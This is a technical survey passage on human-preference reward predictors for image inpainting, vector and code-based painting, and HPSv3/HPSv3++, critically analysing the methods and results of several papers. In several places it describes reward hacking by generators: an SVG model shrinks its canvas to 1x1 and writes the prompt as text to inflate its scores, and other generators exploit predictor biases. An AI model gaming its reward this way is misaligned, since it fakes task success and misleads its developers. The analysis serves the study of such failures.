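$$C=B\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(V)^{1/2}\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,\|\psi^*\|,$$

where $B$ measures the size of the noise. $C$ is the same for every image once the predictor is finished. Only $d(z)$ varies, and it acts as a distance from the labelled data.

In a toy example with two features and $\lambda=1$, 99 labelled images are streets with $z=(1,0)$ and three are animals with $z=(0,1)$. Then $V$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without any ratings of the new images, we can calculate that a new street has a distance of $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$ and a new animal $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$. If $C$ were 2, the street's score would lie within 0.2 of its ideal value, but the animal's could be off by as much as 1.0.

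PrefPaint turns the distance into a weight,

$$\gamma=e^{-0.05\,d(z)+0.7},$$

and multiplies the image's update by it. A fill at distance 4 gets a weight of 1.65, one at distance 14 gets 1.00, and one at distance 24 gets 0.61. If all three have the same score, the generator learns 2.7 times as much from the first as from the last. The weight multiplies the entire update, including the penalty for drift, so an uncertain image also pulls the generator back towards the reference less strongly.

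### What the bound assumes

The formula for $C$ comes from a theorem in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári. They proved it for a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights of limited size. It also assumes that the noise averages zero and is rarely large, and that the features are fixed before the noise occurs.

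PrefPaint meets these conditions only loosely. The 30% of CLIP's layers that were not frozen were trained on the same ratings as the final weights, so the features already contain some of the raters' noise. A taste that all the raters share also breaks the condition that the noise averages zero. If they all overrate blue skies, $\psi^*$ scores them too high as well, and the bound measures the distance from that biased ideal.

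The first condition matters most for reward hacking. A bizarre fill may produce the same features as an ordinary one, and it then gets a small distance and a high weight no matter how wrong its score is.

Another problem is that *PrefPaint* defines the distance as the length of the vector $V^{-1}z$, without the square root, and the inequality doesn't follow from that definition. The main experiment may have used this definition too. Its weights averaged 1.4, which implies an average distance of at least 7, while under the standard definition no labelled image can have a distance above 1. The training fills are unlikely to have been that much further away, because they came from the same incomplete images as the labelled ones.

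Both versions of the distance grow where labelled data are scarce, so the weight is still a reasonable rule of thumb. On validation images, the largest errors tended to rise with distance, and 97.3% of the errors lay below the rising line the researchers drew as a boundary. But Liu and colleagues chose the constants 0.05 and 0.7 by trying several settings, rather than deriving them from the theorem.

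### Results with and without the weight

The table compares training with and without the weight. The win rate is the share of test images on which the trained generator's fill scored higher than the original generator's. "Speed" compares the number of training rounds needed to converge.

| Training | Average weight | Win rate | Average score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | 0.00 | – |
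| No weighting | 1.0 | 69.6% | 0.36 | 1.0× |
| Same weight for every image | 1.4 | 66.0% | 0.34 | 1.8× |
| Same weight for every image | 1.6 | 65.1% | 0.35 | 3.0× |
| Weight based on distance | 1.4 | 71.3% | 0.37 | 2.1× |
| Weight based on distance | 1.6 | 70.5% | 0.36 | 2.0× |

Much of the speedup probably comes from larger updates, since a constant weight also speeds up training, so the rows with a constant weight are the fairest comparison. At the same average weight of 1.4, using the distance added 5.3 points to the win rate. Compared with no weighting, it added only 1.7 points, which could be chance with 2,000 test images. The checklist published with the conference version of *PrefPaint* marks error bars as not applicable.

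A more serious weakness is that PrefPaint's own predictor appears to have decided these wins. The table can't show whether the weight reduced reward hacking, because a generator that exploits the predictor would also win more often. Liu and colleagues also asked ten people to judge about 130 groups of results and report that these judgements agreed well with the predictor's, but this study compared PrefPaint with other generators and did not test the weighting.

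When scored by the same predictor, one fill from PrefPaint was about as good as the best of three from the original generator. In outpainting, the best of three beat a single original fill 73% of the time, and one PrefPaint fill did so 70% of the time.

An independent test was less favourable to PrefPaint. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the vision-language model GPT-4 to rate fills from 0 to 100 for looks, structure and match to a written description. On the BrushBench test images, PrefPaint scored 80.3 and the standard Stable Diffusion inpainting model scored 79.0. On the EditBench images, PrefPaint scored 60.8, while the standard model scored 60.8 in one table and 63.9 in another, apparently because two rows were swapped. ImageReward scored PrefPaint below the standard model on EditBench. PrefPaint's raters never had to judge whether a fill matched a description,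 which may be why it did no better than the standard model on EditBench.

### General predictors and their taste in colour

Collecting 51,000 ratings is expensive, so Yuan and colleagues tried to do without them. They generated 16 fills for each hole, scored them with an existing predictor, and used direct preference optimisation to train the generator on the best and worst fills. They repeated this with nine predictors and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

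Training with most of the predictors improved the generators, but it also gave them the predictors' biases. HPSv2 led to bright, crowded, vivid fills, and PickScore to dim, simple, muted ones. Whether these biases did any harm depended on the generator. BrushNet already produces vivid pictures, and GPT-4 rated it 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training with HPSv2 and 82.7 after training with PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill, which produces plainer pictures, started at 83.9 and did slightly better with HPSv2 (84.7) than with PickScore (84.2). When the researchers trained longer with HPSv2, scores from four common predictors kept improving while GPT-4's ratings fell.

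They remedied this by combining the predictors. Each one ranks the 16 fills, and the fill with the best average rank becomes the preferred example. Averaging ranks instead of scores keeps a predictor with a wide range of scores from dominating the average. The brightness and colour of the resulting fills lay between those obtained with HPSv2 and PickScore, and 30 volunteers in a blind test preferred the trained generators to the originals. However, averaging cancels only opposite errors, and Yuan and colleagues later concluded that this ensemble still suffered from reward hacking because many of the predictors share the same biases.

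### OneReward: tell the predictor what to look for

A predictor that judges every filled mask by the same standard also ignores what the user asked for. It may score an attractive new vase highly even when the user wanted the table cleared. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *OneReward* that the unchanged background can also dominate a whole-image score and hide the quality of the filled part. Their team at ByteDance trained one predictor that takes the task and the criterion as part of its input.

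For each example, the base generator made several candidates with different settings. Raters saw four of them and picked the best and the worst separately for each criterion:

- structure, such as correct outlines and perspective;
- consistency with the surrounding colour, texture and light;
- match to the prompt;
- aesthetics.

The same image can win on its match to the prompt and lose on consistency, and the data record both results. If the candidates hardly differed on a criterion, the researchers discarded that judgement. Object removal had only one criterion, whether the object was gone and the background was clean.

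The predictor is Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters. It receives two images and a question that names the task and the criterion and asks whether the first image is better than the second. If $x^w$ is the winner, $x^l$ the loser and $q$ the question, the loss is

$$L=-\tfrac12\big[\ln P(\text{yes}\mid x^w,x^l,q)+\ln P(\text{no}\mid x^l,x^w,q)\big].$$

Showing the model each pair in both orders discourages a bias towards the first image. Unlike a Bradley–Terry predictor, the model never scores images individually.

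On new pairs, the reward predictor picked the fill that raters preferred 80% to 84% of the time for match to the prompt, 71% to 75% for the other three criteria and 85% for object removal. Each pair consists of the best and the worst of four candidates, so choosing between them is easier than choosing between two random fills.

### From "yes" to a reward

The predictor's answer isn't just a word. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the probability of "yes" changes smoothly with the pixels, so it has a gradient. This allowed Gong and colleagues to train the generator by reward backpropagation in the manner of ReFL:

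1. Choose a task, with a probability of 50% for filling and 25% each for extending and removing. Text rendering counts as a kind of filling.
2. Have a frozen copy of the original generator complete the picture. This is the reference.
3. Start the generator in training from different noise, stop at a random step and jump to its guess at the finished picture.
4. Ask the predictor, once for each criterion, whether the guess is better than the reference.
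5. Adjust the generator to reduce $\max(0,\,\lambda-P(\text{yes}))$, averaged over the criteria.

Here $\lambda$ caps the reward and is intended to limit reward hacking. Suppose it is 0.9 and the four probabilities are 0.70, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.60. The losses are then 0.20, 0.40, 0 and 0.30, which average 0.225. The third probability is above the cap, so that criterion no longer affects the update, and raising the probability further would not reduce the loss.

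A fixed reference gets easier to beat as training goes on. A second version replaces it with a slowly updated average of the generator's own recent parameters. This saves memory and keeps the comparisons difficult, but the generator now only has to beat a recent version of itself, and nothing in the loss ties it to the original model. Gong and colleagues call the results highly competitive, but support this only with example pictures.

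Other teams have since used similar questions. *RewardDance* (2025) also asks a vision-language model which of two images is better and adds written reasoning to the answer. *PaCo-RL* (2025) uses the probability of "yes" or "no" to judge whether two images are consistent. *Think Before You Score* (2026) applies one predictor to both image generation and editing, but goes back to scoring each image separately, using criteria the predictor chooses for each case.

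### How people rated the fills

The company's generator, Seedream 3.0 Fill, learned all the tasks this way, without separate supervised training for each. Forty people then compared it with commercial systems, marking each picture as usable or not and rating several qualities from 1 to 5.

| Task | Test images | Usable: Seedream 3.0 Fill | Usable: best competitor | Style consistency: Seedream 3.0 Fill | Style consistency: best competitor |
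|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 130 | 69.0% | 52.1% (Higgsfield) | 3.76 | 4.13 (Ideogram) |
| Extend, with a description | 100 | 64.7% | 63.1% (Ideogram) | 3.60 | 4.08 (Adobe Photoshop) |
| Extend, no description | 100 | 87.5% | 73.7% (Ideogram) | 4.02 | 4.49 (Adobe Photoshop) |
| Remove an object | 100 | 82.2% | 74.0% (Adobe Photoshop) | – | – |

Seedream also wrote the requested text correctly 70.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the next best system. It led clearly on usability in every task except extending with a description, where the difference was too small to mean much.

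Seedream's weak point was style consistency, where it came last in both extending tasks and third of five systems in filling. The text of *OneReward* nevertheless claims that Seedream led on every quality when extending without a description. None of the predictor's questions was about style as such, and "consistency" meant colour, texture and light. The reward for aesthetics may also have encouraged fills that looked better than the photograph around them.

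These figures compare whole products, so they don't show how much the reward contributed. A better test compares Seedream with and without this training. People rated the trained version better more often than worse on every task.

### What each approach leaves unprotected

PrefPaint's weight reduces the influence of scores in regions with few ratings but doesn't correct them. Training still makes an overrated fill at distance 24 more likely, at 0.61 times the normal strength, so about 1.6 times as many updates would do the same harm. The weight gives no protection against errors in regions with many ratings. If many raters approved oversaturated skies, PrefPaint would give those mistaken scores more weight than most others.

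OneReward reduces a different kind of error, in which a predictor applies the wrong standard to a task. Averaging over several criteria also makes it harder for the generator to raise its reward by improving on one criterion while getting worse on the others. But OneReward doesn't measure how far a picture is from the labelled ones. Training pushes up the predictor's probability of "yes", and the generator can raise it by finding pictures that the predictor wrongly rates highly, so a probability of 0.95 is not a reliable measure of certainty. The generator's picture also always comes first in the question, so any remaining bias towards the first image would inflate the reward. Because every task uses the same predictor, a flaw in it can affect all of them. Gong and colleagues chose a single predictor to avoid building and tuning several, and they don't report how accurate separate predictors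 would be, so it is unclear whether sharing one also improved accuracy.

The two ideas could be combined by computing a distance from the features inside OneReward's predictor and giving less weight to its outputs on unfamiliar pictures. Both predictors, however, stay fixed while the generator changes. Liu and colleagues collected all of PrefPaint's ratings on fills from the original model, before training the generator, although they describe PrefPaint as continuously adapting to users' preferences.

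## Sketches and paintings: judging images made of strokes

Some generators produce instructions rather than pixels. These might be pen movements or lines of drawing code, which a separate program, the renderer, turns into a picture. People can judge the finished picture like any other, but training the generator on their judgements requires a different method.

### Brush strokes and drawing code as actions

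In *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) trained an agent called SPIRAL to paint with a simulated brush. For each stroke, the agent makes eight choices from fixed lists, including an end point on a 32-by-32 grid, one of ten pressure levels, and a colour. The reward is zero until the last stroke and then comes from a discriminator, not from people.

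A language model that writes drawing code picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These choices are discrete, so no gradient passes through them, which rules out reward backpropagation. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* that a renderer called DiffVG can pass a gradient back to a shape's coordinates, because coordinates vary continuously.

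Reinforcement learning still works, and it is simpler here than with diffusion models. The log-probability of a program $o$ for a prompt $c$ is the sum over its tokens,

$$\ln p_\theta(o\mid c)=\sum_l \ln p_\theta(o_l\mid o_{<l},c),$$

and the language model computes every term anyway, without the added noise that Flow-GRPO needs. The difficulty of assigning credit remains, though. When SPIRAL painted faces in 20 strokes, later strokes often completely covered the early ones, perhaps because a single reward at the end says so little about each stroke.

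Code also allows new kinds of reward hacking. Rodriguez and colleagues used automatic rewards, with no human labels, to train language models to write SVG, a text format that describes pictures as shapes. When the task was to copy an image, the generator learned to declare a one-by-one-unit canvas. The renderer then made a tiny picture and the target was shrunk to match, which removed most of the differences between them. When the task was to illustrate a prompt and the reward was the CLIP score, the generator wrote the prompt on the canvas as text. Because the instructions are visible, Rodriguez and colleagues could fix both problems directly, by rendering every picture at the target's size and deleting text elements before scoring.

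### Predictors fitted to other kinds of image

They also found CLIP a weak reward for drawings made of simple shapes, which don't look much like the natural images it was trained on. Predictors such as ImageReward and PickScore could have the same problem. In *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12,957 ratings from five people, who scored how well an SVG picture matched its caption on a scale from 1 to 5. They also used some of the ratings to adapt CLIP to SVG.

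| Scorer | Rank correlation with ratings | Accuracy on pairs with the same caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (small version) | 0.43 | 69.4% |
| PickScore | 0.46 | 75.7% |
| HPSv2 | 0.55 | 75.7% |
| ImageReward | 0.57 | 75.7% |
| Same CLIP, trained on 3.2 million captioned SVGs | 0.54 | 75.8% |
| Same CLIP, then fitted to the human ratings | 0.59 | 77.9% |

The existing predictors did better than the change of medium might suggest, and fitting to human ratings of SVGs added only about two points of accuracy. However, many of these pairs were easy because, for each caption, Cipriano and colleagues took the original drawing and six loosely similar ones from a dataset. Those drawings differ far more than several attempts by one generator would. The ratings also cover only how well a drawing matches its caption, so they can't be used to test whether a predictor can tell a graceful line from a clumsy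 one.

### Facial expressions and Sketch-RNN

The webcam study by Jaques and colleagues used Sketch-RNN, a drawing network trained on a large collection of people's quick sketches. It turns a list of 128 numbers, the latent vector $z$, into a series of pen movements. After the pilot, 28 viewers reacted to 334 sketches, which gave 63 to 69 samples for each class, such as cats or crabs.

The researchers needed to know which expressions meant approval. In the pilot, higher ratings went with more contentment and amusement, and with less sadness and concentration, which shows on the face as a frown. They therefore trained for more of the first pair and less of the second, after adjusting each viewer's expressions for that person's average:

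1. Pick random vectors $z$, have Sketch-RNN draw them, and record viewers' faces.
2. Fit a predictor $D$ that estimates the reaction from $z$ alone.
3. Train a small network $G$ to change a random $z$ into a new vector $z'$ that $D$ scores higher, by minimising $-\ln D(z')$.
4. Give $z'$ to Sketch-RNN, which draws it.

The gradient of $D$ shows directly how to change the 128 numbers, and training requires no new drawings. This is not reinforcement learning, in which $G$ would try out sketches and learn from the reactions. The method is closer to reward backpropagation, except that $D$ scores the vector before Sketch-RNN draws anything, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through pen movements or a renderer. Jaques and colleagues name reinforcement learning as future work.

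$D$ never processes the sketch itself, which is a drawback because Sketch-RNN picks its pen movements partly at random, so the same vector can produce both a tidy cat and a clumsy one. There were also very few samples. Even a simple weighted sum of the 128 inputs could fit 65 reactions perfectly, including the noise. People also looked sadder and less concentrated the more sketches they had seen.

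The method therefore has to be judged on new viewers, and Jaques and colleagues ran two double-blind tests. In the first, 76 people looked at 536 sketches. All four facial expressions changed in the intended direction, but only the changes in amusement and sadness were statistically significant. In the second, 79 people chose between sketches from the steered model and the original. They preferred the steered model's sketches 2,843 times (62%) and the original's 1,770 times (38%).

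That count is the best evidence in the study, because it records deliberate choices rather than smiles. The reported significance ($p<0.0001$) is overstated, because the test treats the 4,613 choices as independent when each person made about 58 of them. Part of the gain may also have been easy to get, since the original model's rhinoceroses were often no better than scribbles, and steering away from the vectors that produce scribbles would win many votes. The researchers did not train a version on ordinary ratings of the same sketches, so it is unclear whether facial expressions were a good substitute for asking people.

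A larger study suggests that facial expressions are a poor guide to how people rate images. In *FERGI*, Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) recorded 33 people looking at 2,827 images that Stable Diffusion had made from the participants' own prompts. The most informative facial movement, a lowered brow, had a correlation of only −0.18 with the rating. Smiling had a correlation of 0.08 with the rating and 0.14 with how extreme the rating was, so people also smiled at very bad pictures. A network that combined 12 facial movements picked the preferred image of a pair 59.4% of the time.

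ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 together were right on 65.8% of pairs. Adding the facial score raised this to 68.6%, so faces provided some information that the images didn't. Feng and colleagues did not train a generator on these scores.

### A painting program with nine rewards

*Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes how a designer and his collaborators trained a language model, Qwen 3.5 35B, to paint watercolours. Given a prompt such as "draw a peach hibiscus in watercolour", the model writes a JavaScript program that uses p5.brush, a library that imitates paint and paper. A browser runs the program, and the resulting picture gets a score. GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, then updates the model.

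The original reward was a weighted sum of nine signals:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| The program runs | 5% |
| It uses the brush library | 5% |
| Its length approaches about 3,000 tokens | 32% |
| HPSv3, a predictor fitted to human preferences | 10% |
| Match to the prompt, judged by GPT-5.4 and Gemini | 8% |
| Recognisability | 10% |
| Aesthetics | 15% |
| Technique | 8% |
| Depth | 7% |

The reward levelled off at about 0.65, and every rollout showed nearly the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals. A program of the right length that ran and used the library would already earn 0.42, whatever the flower looked like.

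Narreddi then examined the signals separately. The length score had reached its maximum by step 30 and was the same for every rollout after that, so it cancelled out when GRPO subtracted the group's average. The last five signals in the table, worth 48% of the reward, correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so they in effect measured a single quality. If five scores with equal spread all correlate at 0.9, averaging them reduces the variance by only 8%, compared with 80% if they are independent. HPSv3 still varied from picture to picture, but it had a weight of only 10%.

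Five accurate judges would also agree with one another, so high correlation alone doesn't show that these judges were wrong. Narreddi does not report how well their scores matched his own opinion. He found that their marks out of ten clustered near zero, so the marks barely distinguished one flower from another.

### Comparing each painting with a hand-rated pool

For the new reward, Narreddi rated 1,664 generated images one at a time as "love", "okay" or "nope". This produced a pool of 581 reference paintings, 117 of them in the "love" tier. A judge model then compared each new painting with two references and decided which was the better hibiscus watercolour. The reward became

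$$R = 0.05\,g + 0.05\,\ell + 0.30\,h + 0.60\,w,$$

where $g$ is 1 if the program runs and uses the brush library, $\ell$ is 1 if its length is acceptable, $h$ is the HPSv3 score and $w$ is the share of comparisons won. A painting that passes both checks, has an HPSv3 score of 0.7 and beats one of its two references gets 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.21 + 0.30 = 0.61.

With only two comparisons, $w$ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and its value depends partly on which references are drawn. If two equally good paintings would each beat half the references, and each is compared with its own random pair, they get different values of $w$ about 62% of the time. GRPO then reinforces one over the other even though neither is better.

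Narreddi reports that the next run reached the old plateau three times faster and kept climbing, while the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. The drop in length is clear, but the comparison of speeds means much less, because a score of 0.65 on one reward isn't equivalent to 0.65 on the other. He kept the base model and training data the same but changed the weights, the length rule, the form of judgement and the reference images together, so we can't tell from these runs which change helped. He also doesn't report having other people vote on the paintings.

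The project is also only a partial example of learning from human judgement. Narreddi did not fit a predictor to his own ratings, though he names this as the next step. HPSv3 was fitted to other people's choices. His own taste entered only through the references he selected, which set the standard a painting had to beat. The judge model determined which of two paintings counted as better. If it ranked bright petals above pale washes, a pool of pale washes would not correct that ranking and might even be easy to beat. A predictor fitted to all 1,664 ratings could also have learned from the more than 1,000 images he left out of the pool.

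### Three reward mixes compared

Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes an open reproduction and comes closest to a controlled experiment. One of the company's engineers rated a new pool of 178 paintings, all made by other AI models, and trained the same Qwen model with three different weightings. The judge compared each painting with four references, using the same four for every painting in a step, so comparisons within a group depended much less on chance.

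| Weight of judge | Weight of HPSv3 | Steps | Average reward, first third | Average reward, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The scores in the rows are for different mixtures, so 0.82 doesn't mean better paintings than 0.72. The changes within the run that used Narreddi's weights are more informative. According to its model card, HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led*, the share of comparisons won rose from 0.36 to 0.70, and the share of the canvas covered with paint rose from 0.11 to 0.23. In the run without the judge, coverage barely changed, though that run was also much shorter.

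Much of what the model learned was to avoid failures. With Narreddi's weights, the number of near-blank or shapeless paintings that scored below 0.3 fell from 99 in the first third of training to 16 in the last, out of about 290 paintings in each third. The good paintings hardly improved in the run without the judge, but they did improve with the judge, as measured by the reward.

The paintings became repetitive again, as they had with Narreddi's original reward. Within each run they looked more and more like versions of one flower, which Hugging Face attributes to GRPO and a pool with a single subject. The engineer found the run with the heaviest judge weight the most varied and interesting, but the engineer had also rated the pool, and the comparison was not blind.

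The reproduction also shows that bad training settings can easily be mistaken for a bad reward. In early runs the score stayed flat, mainly because the learning rate was too low, and neither a new pool nor switching off the judge helped. Even in the later runs, nobody checked whether the judge would give the same painting the same score twice.

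## HPSv3++: predictor accuracy, and why it falls during training

A predictor's accuracy is the share of human comparisons it predicts correctly. Random guessing scores 50% if every pair has a winner, but some benchmarks also let raters call the two images tied or both bad, which lowers the chance level. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of predictors for image editing, reports that random guessing scores 26% on one such benchmark and 33% on another. Accuracy figures from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

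### Rater disagreement as a ceiling

As with ImageReward, rater disagreement limits how accurate a predictor can be. Wu and colleagues estimated this limit on ImagenHub, a benchmark with three human ratings for each edited image. The rank correlation between one person's ratings and another's was 0.42. The correlation with human ratings was also 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general vision-language model, 0.41 for GPT-5, and 0.36 and 0.35 for the two versions of EditReward. These figures are correlations, not percentages of pairs on which people agreed. A predictor that captured the raters' average opinion could exceed 0.42, so it isn't a strict limit.

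Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *RubricRM* how much doubtful labels lower measured accuracy. They had three experts re-label the pairs in GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of about 1,700 comparisons, and kept only those where all three agreed with the original label. HPSv3's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, PickScore's from 70.0% to 79.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.9% to 84.8%. If HPSv3's true accuracy were 81% on all the pairs, random errors in 16% of the labels would lower its measured accuracy to about 71%. But the filter also removed close calls, which are harder to predict even when the label is correct, so the share of wrong labels is probably smaller.

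### PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 in 2026

PickScore and HPSv2 are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. PickScore was trained on choices made by people using an image generator, and HPSv2 on a purpose-built dataset. HPSv3 (2025) starts from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and was trained on HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons.

HPSv3 also estimates its own uncertainty. It gives each image a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single score, and averages the preference probability over the two images' curves. If the curves are centred at 1.2 and 0.4, the plain Bradley–Terry formula gives the first image a 69% chance of winning. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2, the chance drops to about 60%. During fitting, this lets the predictor assign ambiguous pairs a probability closer to 50%.

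*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (May 2026) compared these predictors with general vision-language models that were simply asked which image was better. The table shows accuracy on HPDv3's test set and on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 pairs judged by experts. UnifiedReward is another predictor built on a vision-language model, and its "Thinking" version generates written reasoning before its choice.

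| Scorer | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general model) | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 66.0% | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | 68.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 (general model) | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (general model) | 76.6% | 75.1% |

HPSv2, which is missing from this comparison, scored 55.0% on the second benchmark in Kan and colleagues' tests. With 1,000 pairs, each figure in the last column is uncertain by about three points either way. ImageReward therefore scores barely above chance, and HPSv3's small lead over PickScore may not be real.

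HPSv3 scores 16.7 points higher on HPDv3 than on the other benchmark. Much of that gap seems to come from its training comparisons, which were drawn from the same collection as HPDv3 and so shared its generators, kinds of prompt and rater instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini lose less than two points on the other benchmark, so general difficulty doesn't explain the gap. ImageReward and PickScore lose five to seven, so part of HPSv3's drop may reflect a weakness that older predictors share.

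### Newer generators and later rounds of training

*HPSv3++* (June 2026) describes an attempt to extend HPSv3 to unfamiliar images. The paper distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. The first comes from progress in generators. HPSv3 learned largely from images by older models such as SDXL, and the ability to spot a mangled face is less useful for judging images when every face is well drawn. The second comes from reinforcement learning itself, which shifts the distribution of images from one round to the next.

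Reinforcement learning also makes the predictor's task harder, because the images for a prompt become more alike. Suppose a predictor's estimate of the difference in quality between two images is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the true difference is 1, it picks the better image 84% of the time. If the true difference is 0.2, it does so only 58% of the time. Accuracy on the pairs that matter for training can therefore fall even if the predictor's errors don't grow.

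### 212,000 comparisons from one generator

To build the new dataset, HPDv3++, the researchers generated six images for each of about 185,000 prompts using Qwen-Image, a recent generator whose images were not in HPSv3's training data. Raters picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetics, which here included anatomy, physical plausibility and visible artifacts. If the six images looked equally good on one criterion, the researchers discarded the group for that criterion.

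All the images in a comparison come from the same generator, as they do in Flow-GRPO. Many older datasets pair images from different generators. A predictor can get many of those pairs right by recognising which image came from the stronger generator, but this doesn't help it rank images from the same generator.

The raters made about 309,000 comparisons, and 212,000 remained after cleaning (95,000 on prompt following and 117,000 on aesthetics). The researchers removed bad prompts, duplicates, and any comparison where both a vision-language model and the old HPSv3 disagreed with the rater. The last filter removes careless mistakes, but it also removes cases where the person was right and both models were wrong, which are the most useful for training a new predictor. The test pairs went through the same filter, so they are probably easier than unfiltered pairs.

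### Protecting old knowledge with gradient projection

Fitting a predictor to new comparisons can damage what it learned from the old ones. The researchers therefore computed two gradients at every step, $a$ from a batch of the new data and $b$ from a batch of HPDv3. If the product $a\cdot b$ is positive, a small step that helps with the new data also helps with the old, and they used $a$ unchanged. Otherwise they removed the conflicting part and used

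$$a' = a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b.$$

Suppose there are only two parameters, with $b=(1,0)$ and $a=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. Their dot product is −0.6, so the gradients conflict, and the projected gradient is $(0,\,0.8)$. Training changes only the second parameter, because the old and new data push the first in opposite directions. For a very small step, the old loss stays the same, but only on the batch of old data used in that step.

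### Conditioning on the generator and the training round

The researchers then gave the predictor two extra inputs, making the score $r(x,y\mid c,t)$ for a prompt $x$ and an image $y$. Here $c$ is the generator's capability, which a small network estimates from the images, and $t$ is the stage of training, from 0 to 1, which the user supplies. Together they rescale and shift the features from which the predictor computes its score, so the same image can get different scores early and late in training.

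To fit this part, the researchers used some 54,000 groups of images that no one had judged. Some came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image. The others came from six points in the reinforcement learning of SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. The loss had several terms:

- the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the human comparisons for aesthetics;
- a ranking loss on unjudged pairs from different generators, where the stronger generator's image presumably counts as the winner;
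- the term $-\ln(1+\text{Std})$, where Std is the standard deviation of the scores in a group, which rewards the predictor for spreading its scores out;
- terms that call for a larger increase in spread for stronger generators and later rounds, within limits.

The table shows accuracy after each change. The last two columns are for the new test pairs from Qwen-Image.

| Version | HPDv3 | New pairs: aesthetics | New pairs: following the prompt |
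|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 rebuilt on the newer Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After fitting to the new human comparisons | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After adding conditioning and unjudged images | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The new human comparisons lowered accuracy on HPDv3 by only 1.1 points, which suggests that the gradient projection worked. But the researchers didn't test a version without it, so we don't know how much larger the drop would have been. For aesthetics, the 100,000 new comparisons used in this step did little more than bring the rebuilt model back to the level of the original HPSv3.

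Most of the gain, including ten points on HPDv3, came when the unjudged images were added. HPDv3 covers both weak and strong generators, so the predictor could have improved there by learning from the ranking loss to recognise the stronger generator, without getting better at judging two images from the same generator. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose on the pairs from Qwen-Image alone. Accuracy in judging whether an image follows its prompt rose by 8.3 points, which is surprising because the human comparisons in this step concerned only aesthetics.

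HPSv3++ also did better than HPSv3 on GenAI-Bench (76.3% against 70.8%). It did slightly worse on ImageReward's older test set (66.0% against 66.8%) and on PickScore's.

### Does a wider spread mean a more reliable predictor?

*HPSv3++* assesses reliability during training indirectly, by measuring the spread of scores within a group of images. During reinforcement learning, HPSv3's spread fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while HPSv3++'s rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The researchers conclude that HPSv3, unlike HPSv3++, was losing its ability to tell images apart. A direct test would measure how often each predictor agreed with people's comparisons of images from each stage of training.

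The paper supports this reading with two experiments. The first measured the spread on 500 groups from each of two generators. The original HPSv3 had a spread of 3.53 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was in its training data, and 2.79 on Qwen-Image, which wasn't. Fitting it to the new comparisons roughly doubled the spread on Qwen-Image, to 5.63, and hardly changed the spread on Stable Diffusion. The second experiment trained the predictor directly to widen or narrow its spread on unjudged images. Widening the spread kept accuracy on HPDv3 near 77.5% for 3,000 steps, and narrowing it reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

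The first experiment shows that the spread of scores grows on images like those the predictor was fitted to. This is expected, because the Bradley–Terry loss falls as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores widens, and it would happen even if many of the labels were wrong. The second experiment shows that squeezing the scores together does harm, but widening them didn't make the predictor more accurate. The predictor's accuracy was also measured on HPDv3, not on images from late in training, where the reliability of the scores is in doubt.

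A predictor can be confident and wrong. Suppose a person prefers image A to image B. A predictor that scores A lower by 0.1 gives the person's choice a probability of 47.5%, and one that scores it lower by 3 gives it 4.7%. Both rank the pair wrongly, but the second has thirty times the spread. Conversely, if the images for a prompt have become more alike, an accurate predictor should give them closer scores. The drop from 1.07 to 0.82 could therefore be a correct response to the decline in diversity that the researchers describe.

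The rise for HPSv3++ is weaker evidence still, because the researchers trained the predictor to produce it. The loss pushes the spread towards $1+0.4t$ times its earlier value, or 1.4 times at the end of training. Raising $t$ alone from 0 to 1, on the same images, increased the average spread from 0.72 to 1.05 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 1.24 to 1.60 for SDXL and from 0.99 to 1.21 for Qwen-Image. These increases are smaller than the 2.2-fold rise during reinforcement learning, so something else contributed too.

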